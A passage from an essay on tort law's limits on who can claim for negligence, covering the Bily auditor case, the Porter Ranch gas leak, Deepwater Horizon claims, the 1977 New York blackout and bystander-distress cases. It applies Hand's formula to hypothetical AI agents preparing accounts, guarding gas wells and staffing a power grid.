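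An open agreement to do less work can lower the care an accountant owes. Siliciano (1988), in *Negligent Accounting and the Limits of Instrumental Tort Reform*, notes that newer and smaller companies sometimes have accountants carry out a less rigorous review instead of an audit. If Stern had ordered bookkeeping without verification, the accountants would have had no contractual duty to open the invoices. They would still have had to be honest about what they had done, because a client cannot waive a lender's right not to be deceived. They could have checked the entry or stated on the balance sheet that nobody had, but they could not have certified an unchecked entry as matching the books.

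### The reasons in *Bily*

By 1992 American courts had divided over *Ultramares*. Courts in New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi had endorsed claims by anyone whose reliance was foreseeable. At least nine states stayed close to Cardozo's rule, and most others took a middle course. Chief Justice Lucas (1992) adopted a middle course for California in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*.

The case concerned Osborne Computer, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts for 1982 that showed an operating profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million, and delivered 100 copies of its report. Investors bought in while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it was bankrupt by September 1983. The investors' expert witness counted more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and thought the company had actually lost over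 $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended a letter to the board about weak accounting controls, but his superiors did not follow his advice. The jury rejected claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

Lucas took the award away. Only the client could sue for negligence in the audit itself. An outsider could sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made without reasonable grounds, but only if the auditor had meant the report to influence the kind of transaction the outsider entered. An auditor who knows that the client will use the report to get a $50,000 loan can be liable even to a lender whose name it never heard, but an auditor who does a routine annual audit is not liable to a bank that later relies on it, even though banks commonly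 do. The distinction is meant to give the auditor notice of its possible liability, so that it can charge accordingly or refuse the job.

His main worry was liability out of proportion to fault. When a company fails, the auditor is often the only solvent defendant left, and may face a claim for every dollar that anyone lent or invested. That worry arises only where courts can impose liability, but two of the points supporting it apply even without courts. One is that auditing requires professional judgment. Auditors apply hundreds of broadly worded standards and can examine only samples, so careful people will disagree. This is a good reason not to treat every missed error as a fault, but it doesn't justify making fewer checks because the reader is a lender. Justice Kennard wrote in dissent that the standard of care already allows for judgment, since accountants only have to do what their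 profession considers reasonable.

The other point is about causation. Lucas doubted that investors eager to invest in one of the fastest-growing companies in American history would have withheld all their money if they had known of a $3 million loss. If he was right, a mistake in the report was less likely to cause their losses, and an auditor could fairly use a lower probability in Hand's formula. The reduction would be smaller for a bank that relied mainly on the balance sheet.

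Lucas also argued that lenders and investors can protect themselves by examining the books, commissioning their own audit, or demanding security. Victor Goldberg (1988), in *Accountable Accountants*, suggested that a lender could make the borrower post a bond that would pay out if the borrower defaulted and the audit turned out to be negligent. He also argued that, as a first approximation, making accountants liable would not change how carefully they work. If perfect insurance against losses from careless audits were available, accountants who were liable would buy it and pass the cost to their clients, and if they were not liable, the clients or the lenders would buy it. Either way, an insurer would pay for the same losses and have the same incentive to monitor the accountant.

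Goldberg conceded that real insurance is imperfect and bargaining is expensive. But even with perfect insurance, his argument depends on somebody having a reason to make the accountant careful. The argument is about who should bear the losses from careless audits, so an accountant can't use it to justify carelessness.

Self-protection matters to conduct when it has actually happened. A lender holding good collateral will lose less from a false balance sheet, so *L* is smaller. The mere possibility of protection matters much less. Kennard objected that small investors can't afford their own audits, and that it would be wasteful for every lender to repeat the same work. Shampaine had already pointed out that, for practical reasons, creditors usually don't seek other protection, and that accountants must know this.

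The court's last main reason was that wider liability would probably not improve audits. Accountants might avoid risky young industries because they would expect to be sued whenever a client failed, however good the audit. This is a prediction about the effects of lawsuits, so it doesn't help someone decide how well to do an audit. Kennard thought it was also a guess, because nobody had shown whether audits cost more in New Jersey than in New York.

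Kennard's better argument was about incentives. A client is not harmed when its auditor misses mistakes in the client's own statements, and it mostly wants a clean report. If only the client can sue, an auditor who knows of no particular lender has little to fear from doing a bad job. The exception for intended readers makes this worse in one way, because an auditor can escape liability by arranging not to learn who they are.

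Auditors also have obligations outside tort law. Lucas's own opinion quotes the profession's standards, which recognise a responsibility to lenders and investors who rely on accountants' work. It also describes federal securities law, under which an accountant who certifies part of a misleading share registration can be liable to buyers unless the accountant made a reasonable investigation. Investors sometimes recover money from auditors. Bloomberg Law's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that Deloitte agreed to pay Scana's shareholders $34 million over audits relating to an abandoned nuclear plant.

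### An AI agent preparing accounts

All of these cases involve human accountants, so applying them to an AI agent is an inference. Suppose a furniture wholesaler has an agent prepare its year-end accounts. The agent knows that the owner will send them to lenders, but not which ones. It finds a $90,000 receivable with no delivery record. Tracing the delivery would cost $300, and the agent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the sale never happened. A false entry would cost the wholesaler about $5,000 to sort out later and lenders about $60,000. The expected loss to the wholesaler alone is $100, which doesn't justify the check, but including the lenders raises it to $1,300, which does.

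If the owner asked for accounts prepared to a professional standard, and that standard calls for evidence of a sale this large, the agent should trace the delivery and doesn't have to settle whether the lenders' losses count. If the owner told it to skip such checks to save money, the agent has to consider the lenders directly, and it shouldn't leave out the $1,200 of expected harm to them just because they can't sue. It should consider whether they will rely on the figure and whether they can protect themselves, which they can hardly do if they don't know the figure is doubtful.

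The agent could therefore mark the receivable as unverified. Adding a note takes almost no effort and gives the lenders the chance to protect themselves that Lucas assumed they had. If the owner orders the agent to delete the note and describe every figure as checked, the agent should refuse, because it would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have. That is fraud in Cardozo's sense, and saving the owner $300 would not excuse it.

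The agent also has less excuse than an auditor for leaving errors in the financial statements, because it is writing them. Lucas was lenient partly because an auditor only gives an opinion on statements that the client writes.

The agent also should not avoid finding out who will read the accounts, though an agent concerned only with legal exposure might prefer not to know, for the reason Kennard gave. If the agent learns that a bank is about to lend $400,000 largely because of these accounts, the possible loss is larger than it had assumed, and the $300 check is even more clearly worth making.

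## Lost business after a gas leak and an oil spill

The lender in *Ultramares* could have refused to rely on the audit, but the shops and restaurants of Porter Ranch had no such choice when gas began escaping from a storage field in the surrounding hills in October 2015. Porter Ranch is a suburb of about 30,000 people on the edge of Los Angeles. Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) stores up to 80 billion cubic feet of gas in the field, in an old oil reservoir. The leak released up to 55 tons an hour. Residents complained of headaches and breathing problems, and children had nosebleeds at school. The county health department ordered the company to set up a relocation programme for people living within five miles, and about 15,000 left, some for places hundreds of miles away. SoCalGas took four months to stop the leak.

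With so many customers gone, enrolment at a taekwondo school collapsed and a building contractor lost a quarter of its trade. Local businesses sued SoCalGas for lost income, on behalf of everyone doing business within five miles of the field. None of the named businesses claimed that the gas had injured anyone or damaged property, so their losses were purely economic. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held unanimously, in an opinion by Justice Cuéllar, that they could not recover in negligence.

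Five years before the leak, an oil spill from a BP well cost businesses along the Gulf of Mexico billions of dollars. A federal statute allowed some people to claim lost profits even if the oil had never touched their property. The California court rejected the shops' claims partly because it feared the consequences of allowing such claims, and the Gulf spill gives some evidence about whether that fear was justified.

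### Compensation or precautions

Cuéllar wrote that the claims were "best not treated as compensable in negligence", which concerns who gets paid. But he also wrote that SoCalGas had "no tort duty to guard against purely economic losses", which an engineer deciding how often to inspect a gas well could easily take as guidance.

Other parts of the opinion favour the narrower reading. Cuéllar distinguished the question of tort duty from the "legal and practical reasons" SoCalGas had "to prevent injury of any kind". He added that the company of course had a tort duty to guard against physical injury and property damage. He also took seriously the worry that SoCalGas would have too little reason to be careful, and replied that it still faced consequences. About 50,000 claimants were suing over property damage, and the company had spent some $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to pay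 local authorities another $120 million. The court would hardly have needed to give this reassurance if it thought the company could disregard the shops.

The trial judge, John Shepard Wiley, had let the case proceed because companies that don't face the full cost of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions". Suppose a $400,000 safety valve would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blowout that would do $300 million of physical damage and cost local businesses another $200 million. The expected physical damage is $300,000, so a company that pays only for that will not buy the valve. Including the businesses' losses raises the expected harm to $500,000, which makes the valve worth buying. Cuéllar's list of other costs only partly answers Wiley, because none of those costs rises in proportion to the businesses' losses.

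Nockleby (2020), a law professor who helped to organise a brief to the court from California tort scholars, goes further than Wiley. In *When Losses Are Too Big*, he argues that the finding of no duty "directs SoCalGas instead to ignore those losses" when it decides which precautions to take. He is right that the ruling gives the company an incentive to ignore them, but it does not instruct the company to do so. The ruling lowers the damages the company can expect to pay, and a company that cares only about what it pays will take less care, as Priel's cynic would expect. An AI agent that took the ruling as an order to ignore the shops would underinvest in precautions in the same way, without even having the company's motive.

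Nockleby also quotes another tort scholar, Oscar Gray, who holds that people ought to take reasonable care towards the foreseeable victims of their negligence, whatever limits the law puts on liability. He also suggests that courts treat these losses as a question of duty because that lets a judge dismiss the case before anyone gathers evidence. That convenience for courts doesn't give anyone a reason to leave a well uninspected.

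A consultant hired by the state's utility regulator later found that corrosion had ruptured the outer casing of a well drilled in the 1950s. According to the regulator, SoCalGas had been pumping gas through both the inner tube and the casing, so the casing was the only barrier. The company had had more than sixty casing leaks without investigating them in detail, and it did no risk assessment. It owed the residents of Porter Ranch better care, which would also have protected the shops. As with the auditors' duty to their client, the no-duty rule matters most for precautions that physical safety alone would not justify, such as the valve in the example.

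### Where the court could not draw a line

Most of Cuéllar's reasoning is about how hard it is to decide which businesses to compensate. The claimants proposed a five-mile limit because officials had used that distance for the relocation programme, but the company had extended the programme beyond five miles during the leak. Cuéllar also could not see why a business 4.9 miles away should recover when one 5.1 miles away could not. A business six miles away might be hit just as hard, and one ten miles away might depend on supplying shops in Porter Ranch. Employees who lost wages could sue next.

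Limiting liability by time was no easier. The businesses alleged that trade would never return to normal while the storage field remained in use, so their claims had no obvious end. The court considered compensating only businesses that had closed, but then a restaurant with few customers would do better to close than to stay open. The court was also reluctant to decide case by case, because its similar approach to emotional distress claims had produced inconsistent results.

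Nockleby answers that law draws arbitrary lines all the time. The police can fine a careful driver for doing 56 miles an hour where the limit is 55 and ignore an inattentive one doing 54. He would compensate businesses inside the evacuation zone for the four months of the evacuation, at least where the defendant had been grossly negligent. Some deserving businesses would still get nothing, but he does not think that justifies giving nothing to all of them. The business at 5.1 miles might even have gained customers who were avoiding the zone.

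This is a good reply to the complaint about arbitrariness, but it doesn't answer the court's best argument. If liability grew with the size of the evacuation zone, a company that cared only about money would want a small zone. It might lobby officials against evacuating, or give them reassuring data about the leak. Officials often depend on the company for that data, as they did here. Under the existing rule, the company pays for injuries but not for lost trade, so it has a financial interest in a large evacuation.

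Someone deciding whether to replace a corroded casing faces none of these difficulties. If no court could hear a claim, nobody would need to choose between the businesses at 4.9 and 5.1 miles, and no company could reduce its bill by shrinking an evacuation, but both businesses would still lose their customers.

The argument about evacuation does, however, point to a risk in having an agent count the shops' losses. Once a leak has started, evacuating the town hurts its businesses, so an agent trying to protect them might understate the leak. It should instead give health officials complete and accurate figures, because they have to weigh the danger to residents. The shops' losses are a reason to prevent a leak or stop it quickly, but they never justify misleading the people who decide whether to evacuate.

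### Ruinous bills and agreement among courts

The court also feared liability out of proportion to fault. It relied on a 1985 opinion by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote that losses from oil spills spread from firm to firm in the way Farnsworth describes. Another federal court argued that same year that the victims could insure themselves more easily. An insurer cannot set a sensible premium for a shipowner whose possible liability has no limit, but a bait shop's owner can estimate how much income the shop could lose.

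Nockleby finds it odd to worry about liability out of proportion to fault in what others have called the worst gas leak in American history. The objection has some force if SoCalGas was as careless as the consultant's findings suggest. But Cuéllar was making a rule for industrial accidents in general, and some of them start with a moment's inattention. The dispute hardly matters to someone choosing precautions, since Hand's formula takes into account the cost of an inspection and not the size of the damages.

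Cuéllar conceded that many of the business interruption insurance policies then on sale might not cover losses like these. He hoped that insurers would offer better ones now that businesses knew they could not sue. That may be a sensible way to encourage a market, but later policies could not help businesses that had lost income in 2015, such as the taekwondo school.

His remaining reason was that almost every other American court had done the same. New York's highest court rejected claims by shops that lost weeks of trade after the partial collapse of a Manhattan office tower closed more than a dozen blocks. Courts in Massachusetts, Iowa and West Virginia had rejected claims after bridge accidents much like the one in the routing example. The clearest exception was New Jersey, whose supreme court let an airline sue over a railway fire that had shut its terminal for twelve hours. It allowed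 claims by an identifiable group that the defendant had reason to know was likely to suffer such losses. Few other courts followed it, and Rabin later called the decision "a lonely outpost".

A federal appeals court had also let commercial fishermen recover after an oil spill off Santa Barbara. Cuéllar attributed that ruling to the old maritime tradition of favouring seamen. Nockleby objects that both sides in the case had agreed to apply California tort law, which makes the ruling harder to discount.

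A court can reasonably refuse damages to stay consistent with other states, since businesses and insurers can plan around a settled rule. But that consistency is weak evidence about how an AI agent should act, because the other courts mostly cited the same concerns about endless claims and unlimited liability. Cuéllar called the outcome "the least-worst rule" and acknowledged that nearly everyone follows a rule "that few (if any) entirely like".

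The agreement is also narrower than a list of American cases suggests. Nockleby reports that several European systems allow recovery for pure economic loss and would examine each link in the chain of causes. Under that approach, the court in Porter Ranch would have to ask whether negligence caused the blowout, whether the blowout caused the evacuation, whether the evacuation removed the customers, and whether their absence, rather than some other change, reduced each shop's income. He cites a 2003 volume, edited by Mauro Bussani and Vernon Palmer, on how thirteen European countries would handle hypothetical cases. The comparison is evidence that a legal system can use causation to decide which of these claims succeed, instead of rejecting them all. But hypothetical cases can't show how many people sue in practice or how much it costs to sort their claims.

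A 1997 Australian case arose after cattle ate the stubble of cotton treated with an insecticide, and the contamination hurt businesses throughout the beef trade. The court allowed claims by the cattle's owners and buyers, by feedlot operators who had to keep the animals apart, and by people who had unknowingly bought the meat. It rejected claims by firms that transported cotton waste, whose losses had no direct connection with the contaminated animals. This test would be harder to apply to Porter Ranch, because contact with a cloud of gas is harder to establish than contact with a particular animal. Nockleby would use the evacuation order instead.

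California's legislature had already drawn a line for oil spills. Anyone who earns at least 25 per cent of their income from activities that use natural resources can claim profits lost through damage to those resources, without proving that the polluter was at fault. That threshold is about as arbitrary as one of five miles. Cuéllar thought legislators were better placed than judges to choose such a number, because they had access to expertise and answered to the public. So his difficulty was partly about who should draw the line, which has even less to do with how to look after a gas well.

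### A million claims after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and causing what Biz New Orleans' *$5B In BP Oil Spill Settlement Payments So Far* describes as the worst offshore spill in American history. Under the federal Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the companies responsible for a spill must pay for profits that people lose because of damage to natural resources. A fishing crew could therefore claim lost profits even though it did not own the fish. BP agreed to set aside at least $20 billion. From August 2010, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, a fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, handled the claims.

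The flood of claims that judges had predicted did arrive. BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012), commissioned by the US Justice Department, reports more than one million claims in about a year and a half, from over 550,000 claimants in all 50 states and 39 foreign countries. The facility paid more than $6.2 billion to over 220,000 claimants, almost all of it for lost earnings or profits, and turned down about 60 per cent of those who applied.

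To sort the claims, the fund drew lines of the kind that Cuéllar thought unworkable for a court. If a business was in a postcode along the shore and depended heavily on the Gulf's resources or tourism, the fund presumed that the spill had caused its losses. It treated New Orleans the same way because of its tourist trade, although the city is not on the shore. A business further inland, or one on the shore that depended less on the Gulf, had to pass a financial test. In essence, its revenue, compared with the same periods in 2008 and 2009, had to have fallen more sharply after the spill than in the months just before it. A business that failed the test could still qualify with a document from the time, such as a cancelled order, that linked its loss to the spill. Businesses beyond the Gulf counties always needed such a document.

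These lines were rough. The fund's economic adviser had deliberately recommended a generous category for businesses near the shore, knowing that some would receive money even though the spill had cost them nothing. Inland, the demand for documents probably excluded people with real losses. Only 11.3 per cent of the businesses and 2.8 per cent of the individuals who had to produce a document did so. The fund refused 54 per cent of claims from the shore and 76 per cent of claims from the parts of the Gulf states outside the designated counties.

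The work also took many people. More than 475,000 claims arrived in the first three months. That autumn, one contractor at times had over 1,000 people working on them and another had over 2,400, in addition to adjusters and forensic accountants. BDO Consulting found that errors had left almost 7,300 claimants underpaid by a total of more than $64 million, about one per cent of what the fund had paid. This small share suggests that the fund applied its own rules consistently, but the evaluators did not try to judge whether those rules picked out the right people.

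In 2012 BP settled a class action, and a programme supervised by a federal court replaced the fund. During the changeover, an interim process paid about $405 million on nearly 16,000 claims (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2012). BP expected the settlement to cost roughly $7.8 billion for more than 100,000 claims, but the amount had no cap (Claims Journal, 2013). The court's closing *Order Regarding the Court Supervised Settlement Program* (2021) reported that, after eight years, the awards came to over $12 billion on more than 178,000 claims. About 20,000 other claimants had left the programme for separate settlements worth about $5.1 billion. In total, the fund and its successors paid more than $23 billion, although the settlement also covered some property damage.

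BP later complained that the settlement programme's administrator, Patrick Juneau, was paying businesses whose losses had nothing to do with the spill. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BP Oil Spill Update* explains that BP read the settlement as implicitly requiring each claimant to show that the spill caused its losses. BP also objected that Juneau let claimants count revenue and expenses in ways that did not match. Biz New Orleans reports that the courts rejected the complaint about causation. The dispute was largely over what BP had agreed to, so it is weaker evidence of whether a court could have traced the losses.

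A judge appointed Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to investigate suspected corruption in the programme. Claims Journal's *Freeh* (2013) reports that he urged the Justice Department to look into whether several lawyers had plotted to corrupt the programme, but found no wrongdoing by Juneau. His recommendation is no basis for estimating how many claims were false, although large sums and simple formulas do attract cheats.

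### What the claims reveal about floodgates

The spill strongly supports one part of the floodgates argument, because a single accident produced more claims than any ordinary court could try, most of them for lost income. It also supports the worry about indeterminate liability. BP negotiated the settlement two years after the spill, and its estimate was still less than half of the final cost, counting the separate settlements.

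However, the fund and the court's programme did sort such claims, with errors in both directions, which counts against the idea that nobody could. They paid hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom could not have recovered that money under the ordinary negligence rule.

But judges did not have to hear a million cases, because BP paid, contractors sorted the claims, and formulas replaced trials. Nobody had to prove that BP had been careless. BP was also exceptionally rich. Associated Press' *Payments From 2012 BP Settlement $7.9B So Far* reports that by 2016 BP expected the spill to cost it $61.6 billion in all, and the company stayed in business. The haulage company in the routing example could not pay even a small fraction of that, so a wider duty might leave most of its victims with a claim against a bankrupt firm.

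The number of claims may also be misleading. The fund sent out mass mailings, held town hall meetings and let people apply on a form, and BP's $20 billion was well publicised. BDO Consulting thought this had undoubtedly attracted people who had lost nothing. Suing is slower and more expensive, so a right to sue in negligence would probably have brought fewer claims, but a court would have taken far longer to handle each one.

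We also can't tell from the spill whether liability for lost profits makes companies more careful, as Wiley argued. The Oil Pollution Act had been in force for almost twenty years when the rig exploded, so it failed to prevent this accident. It may have prevented others, but nobody can count those by studying one that happened.

Other predicted floods of lawsuits never came. Levy's *Judging the Flood of Litigation* found about sixty US Supreme Court cases in which justices raised or discussed a floodgates argument, fourteen of them between 2010 and 2013. In one of these, from 2010, the Court dismissed a warning about new claims, noting that no flood had followed a similar warning in 1985. These cases concerned matters such as prisoners' rights and federal statutes, and none involved thousands of businesses losing money in one accident. They give reason to distrust floodgates arguments in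 general, but the Gulf spill is much better evidence about industrial disasters.

Levy's main contribution is to separate the arguments by whom they protect. She sees some initial legitimacy in the arguments that new claims would stop government officials from doing their work or draw cases away from the state courts, because these reflect the proper relations between institutions. She thinks an argument that merely protects the federal courts from extra work needs a justification that the justices have not supplied. Hearing cases is the courts' job, and they can manage the load by dismissing weak claims early, deciding some without a trial and penalising lawyers who bring frivolous ones. Congress can also create more judgeships. Levy would therefore presume against arguments about the federal courts' workload, though she leaves room for an extreme case in which a ruling would bring hundreds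 of thousands of new claims a year.

The Gulf spill comes close to that extreme, so even on her view a court might be entitled to refuse. But concern for the courts is, if anything, a reason to drill more carefully, because preventing a blowout also prevents the lawsuits it would cause.

### Estimating a total without a boundary

Neither disaster involved an AI agent, so what follows about agents is an inference. Suppose SoCalGas has an agent that decides which wells need new safety valves. Does the agent have to solve the problem that the Californian court could not solve before it can take the shops' lost business into account?

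The arbitrariness of a five-mile boundary mostly doesn't matter for the agent. A court has to decide each claim, and a business 5.1 miles away can fairly ask why it gets nothing. The agent needs only an estimate of the total loss, and the boundary may be perfectly good for that. If the agent stops counting at five miles, it leaves out some real losses and its total is a little too low, but nobody loses a claim as a result.

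Nockleby mentions a thought experiment by the economist Harold Demsetz that suits an AI agent well. If SoCalGas owned every property and business in the area, it would consider all their losses when deciding how to run its wells, without needing a theory about which of them deserved compensation. It would want to know roughly how much income it would lose in a blowout.

A rough answer is often enough. In the earlier example, the valve costs $400,000, and the expected physical damage justifies $300,000 of that. At a one-in-a-thousand risk, the valve is worth buying if a blowout would cost businesses more than $100 million. If shops within five miles alone would lose $150 million, the agent can order the valve without tracing suppliers ten miles away. If all the businesses it could plausibly include would lose only $40 million, it can also stop counting, because the valve is not worth its price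 on these figures.

The hard cases arise when the answer depends on how far from the accident the agent counts losses. Suppose nearby shops would lose $80 million, and more distant businesses might lose anything from nothing to $60 million. The agent then faces some of the same problems as a court. It has to judge how long customers would stay away and whether a supplier would find other buyers. It also has to decide how to treat trade that moves to a rival, which raises the separate question of whether such a loss is a social cost at all. But these are uncertainties about what would happen, so the agent can treat them like its uncertainty about the blowout itself, by using a range and giving less weight to the less likely losses. Entering zero because the exact figure is unknown would be a mistake.

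Tracing losses also takes time and money, so an agent has good reason to set its own limit on how far it looks. An agent parking a delivery van should not spend an hour modelling the effects of a blocked lane on the city's economy. It could count the obvious losses nearby and look further only when the decision is close and the stakes are high enough to justify the search. A company with hundreds of agents might reasonably give them all the same radius, so that it can predict what they will spend on precautions. That radius might look just like the five-mile limit that Cuéllar rejected, but the company could change it whenever it proved too small, whereas a court would have to defend it to every business outside it.

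Distance will be less useful to an agent that works with software, because a software failure can hurt businesses on several continents without affecting one next door. Cuéllar expressed no view on whether the line-drawing problems persist "in cyberspace". But a software supplier often has a list of the customers that run its program, so its agent may be able to estimate who would lose business more easily than SoCalGas could have in Porter Ranch.

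## A city blackout and an injured parent: refusals because too many could claim

Cuéllar refused to let the shops of Porter Ranch sue over lost trade, but he assumed that SoCalGas had to guard against physical injury. New York's highest court, however, has turned away a man who was injured falling down a flight of stairs, because too many others could have brought claims like his.

On July 13, 1977, Consolidated Edison's power system failed, leaving most of New York City dark for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, lived in a Queens apartment building whose water supply depended on an electric pump. On the second day he set out for the basement to get water, fell on the dark, defective stairs, and was injured. He sued his landlord over the stairs and Con Edison over the blackout.

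A jury in an earlier case had found Con Edison grossly negligent, and the courts did not let the company dispute that finding again. After lightning struck the system, for example, an employee had not followed instructions to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the network. Writing for five of the seven judges in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, Kaye (1985) nevertheless held that Con Edison had owed Strauss no duty of care.

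### Customers and everyone else

Strauss bought the electricity for his apartment from Con Edison, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs where he fell. Kaye limited Con Edison's liability to what its contract with Strauss covered, so the company was not liable for his fall. She accepted that the fall might have been foreseeable, and that ordinary tort principles might have let some of the excluded people recover damages.

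Kaye worried that if a tenant could sue, so could the tenant's guests, people making deliveries, a shop's customers and the occupants of an office block. Justice Gibbons, dissenting in the court below, had thought the tenants of one building were a limited and known group. Kaye answered that Con Edison had the same arrangement with millions of other customers, so the city had many such groups.

Her line means nothing in a control room, because the same network supplies both the apartment and the stairs.

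New York's courts have applied the rule firmly. In *Longo v. New York City Educational Construction Fund*, a man who had fallen down the stairs of his building on the night of the blackout lost the $78,138.27 judgment he had won after a jury trial. In another case, the New York Court of Appeals (1985) refused to make Con Edison contribute to a city's possible liability to an injured person, because that would have undone the policy behind *Strauss*. These decisions settled whether the victim, the city or the utility would bear a loss, but they did not change Con Edison's statutory obligation to supply power to everyone who applied for it.

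### Would the claims have ruined Con Edison?

Judge Meyer, dissenting, agreed that policy could limit a duty, but thought the majority had relied on "nothing more than assumption". Nobody had estimated what the claims would come to. Con Edison could ask the state's Public Service Commission to let it cover the judgments through higher rates or a lower return to its shareholders. Under its approved rates, it was already liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the company didn't pay, the injured would, or the state would have to support those whose savings ran out.

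Meyer called it perverse that a company should be less responsible the more people it injured. He conceded that some cases might require that result, but he would have made Con Edison prove to a judge that the liability would be catastrophic. Kaye replied that the court was setting a rule for other blackouts too, and did not need a hearing to see the obvious effects of a city losing its power.

Meyer seems right about the evidence. Kaye fairly objected that a general rule should not depend on one company's accounts in one bad year, but Meyer had offered to accept a general forecast instead. For someone running a power network, though, it hardly matters which of them was right. Con Edison could have proved that the claims would ruin it only by showing how many people a blackout hurts and how badly, and that evidence would be an excellent reason to prevent blackouts.

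### An AI agent running a grid

The judges were writing about a company run by people, so applying their reasoning to AI agents is an inference. Suppose a utility with three million customers uses an AI agent to plan control-room staffing. An extra night controller would cost $400,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a city-wide blackout by 0.2 percentage points. A blackout would do $50 million of harm to people who could sue and $300 million to people who could not. If the agent counts only the people who could sue, the controller prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year and isn't worth hiring. If it counts everyone, the figure is $700,000, which is more than the controller costs.

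Even if paying damages for a blackout would make electricity unaffordable, as the utility might argue, taking care to prevent one could still be worth the cost. If a blackout happened once in 50 years, compensating everyone would cost an average of $7 million a year, or about $2.33 per customer, plus the expense of handling the claims. If the harm were a hundred times greater, compensation would cost each customer about $233 a year. Some households could not pay that, and a court might well be right to limit the claims. But the extra controller would still cost 13 cents per customer and would prevent $70 million of expected harm a year, making it a much better bargain than at the original scale.

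The utility's bankruptcy could itself do harm if it interrupted the power supply. But the bankruptcy would result from damages for a blackout, so an agent worried about it has one more reason to prevent the blackout.

Precautions can also be unaffordable, and that objection would apply even if there were no courts, because people would still have to pay their electricity bills. Hand's formula answers most of it, since it doesn't require precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. The cost should include the effects of high bills on people, such as those who stop heating their homes. But the formula compares totals, regardless of who pays. New cables that cost $300 million a year and prevented $400 million of harm would pass, even if they added $100 to the average customer's yearly bill and some households couldn't afford it. An agent should refer a choice like this to the company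 and its regulator, who can decide how to share the cost.

In the lower court's decision in *Strauss v Belle Realty Co*, Gibbons wrote that Con Edison could "fairly easily" have prevented the 1977 blackout, and that a duty would have required only slight care from the company.

Load shedding hurts people in the same way as a blackout. If the agent darkens one district to save the city, someone there may fall on the stairs and, like Strauss, may be unable to sue. An agent that counted only potential claimants would therefore underestimate the harm of both shedding load and waiting. Counting everyone gives it a reason to act before the whole network fails, to warn the district, and to restore its power quickly.

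### Nine children and one light fitting

When a careless act injures one person, the family's loss is harder to price than an injury such as a broken hip, which at least has a medical bill. On March 21, 1972, the cover of a light fitting fell on Patricia Borer in the American Airlines terminal at Kennedy Airport. She had a claim for her own injuries. Under a 1974 California decision, her husband could also claim for loss of consortium, which covers the companionship, affection, sexual relations and household services that an injured spouse can no longer give. Her nine children each asked for $100,000 for the loss of her care and guidance. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Borer v. American Airlines, Inc.*, Tobriner (1977) rejected the children's claims but wrote that the court did not doubt "the reality or the magnitude" of what they had suffered.

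One of his reasons was the number of possible claims. The children would add nine claims to a single accident, and Borer's parents, siblings, friends and colleagues had lost her company too. The public would pay through higher insurance premiums, and some people would respond by going without insurance. He also saw no standard by which a court could decide that $10,000 for one child was too little or $500,000 too much. He thought money would do the children little good, because they would become "unusually wealthy men and women" by the time they no longer needed much mothering. In a companion case, the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by the parents of an injured 16-year-old for mostly the same reasons.

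The last reason favours more care. Someone who carelessly breaks a window can pay for a new one and leave the owner about as well off as before. Nobody can do that for a child who has lost a mother's attention, so the only way to help the child is to prevent the accident. This also limits Priel's claim that it is sometimes better to let a tort happen and compensate the victim, because that claim depends on compensation making up for the loss.

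Losses are hard for both agents and courts to measure, but this is a less serious problem for an agent. Suppose an agent schedules maintenance at an airport, and a $60 inspection would remove a one-in-10,000 chance that a fitting falls and does $500,000 of harm to the person underneath. The expected harm to that person is only $50, but the inspection is worthwhile if the losses to the victim's family would average more than the equivalent of $100,000. The agent can reasonably judge whether they would without deciding what each child should receive.

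### A mother who arrived too late

Relatives may also become ill from the shock of an accident. An earlier Californian decision by Tobriner, *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), let a mother claim damages after she saw a car kill her daughter. Courts then had to decide whether the shock was foreseeable by considering how near the relative was, whether she saw the accident happen, and how closely she was related to the victim. The results were inconsistent. One court allowed a claim by a mother who had seen neighbours pull her three-year-old from a swimming pool. Another rejected a claim by the parents of a child who was electrocuted by a water cooler in a yard while they were indoors. They reached him in under a minute and found him gagging in a puddle, but he had already let go of the cooler.

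On December 8, 1980, James La Chusa's car hit a boy named John Thing. His mother, Maria, was nearby but neither saw nor heard it. Her daughter told her, and she ran to the road, found John bleeding and unconscious, and thought he was dead. In *Thing v. La Chusa*, Eagleson (1989) rejected her claim and replaced the flexible approach with three conditions. A plaintiff must be closely related to the victim, must be present when the injury happens and know that it is happening, and must suffer serious distress beyond what an unconnected witness would feel. In *Downey v. City of Riverside*, Kruger (2024) still treats presence and awareness as required in California.

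Eagleson admitted that these lines were arbitrary. He wanted rules that lawyers and lower courts could apply, and he feared liability that was out of proportion to fault and that nobody could insure against at an acceptable cost. He also worded the result as an exemption from payment, writing that a careless person owes no legally recognised duty "to make monetary amends" to everyone whom an accident distresses.

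The second condition could hardly guide a driver anyway. Whether John's mother could sue depended on whether she was looking at the moment of impact, and La Chusa couldn't have known that when he was deciding how fast to approach the boy. A rule that depends on facts nobody can know until the accident has happened can only help courts sort claims afterwards.

Justice Kaufman agreed that Maria Thing should lose, but thought arbitrary lines would damage public confidence in the courts. He wanted to abolish these claims for everyone who had not been in physical danger. All parents risk losing a child, he argued, and carelessness causes only a small part of that suffering, so the law cannot sensibly protect people from it. This may be a good reason for courts not to compensate grief, but it is a poor reason for drivers to disregard the grief they could cause, because they can slow down near children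 even though they can't do much about illness or old age.

### What a doctor is responsible for

Most of the reasons in these American cases concern claims, awards and workable rules. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court gave similar reasons and added one about what doctors are supposed to do.

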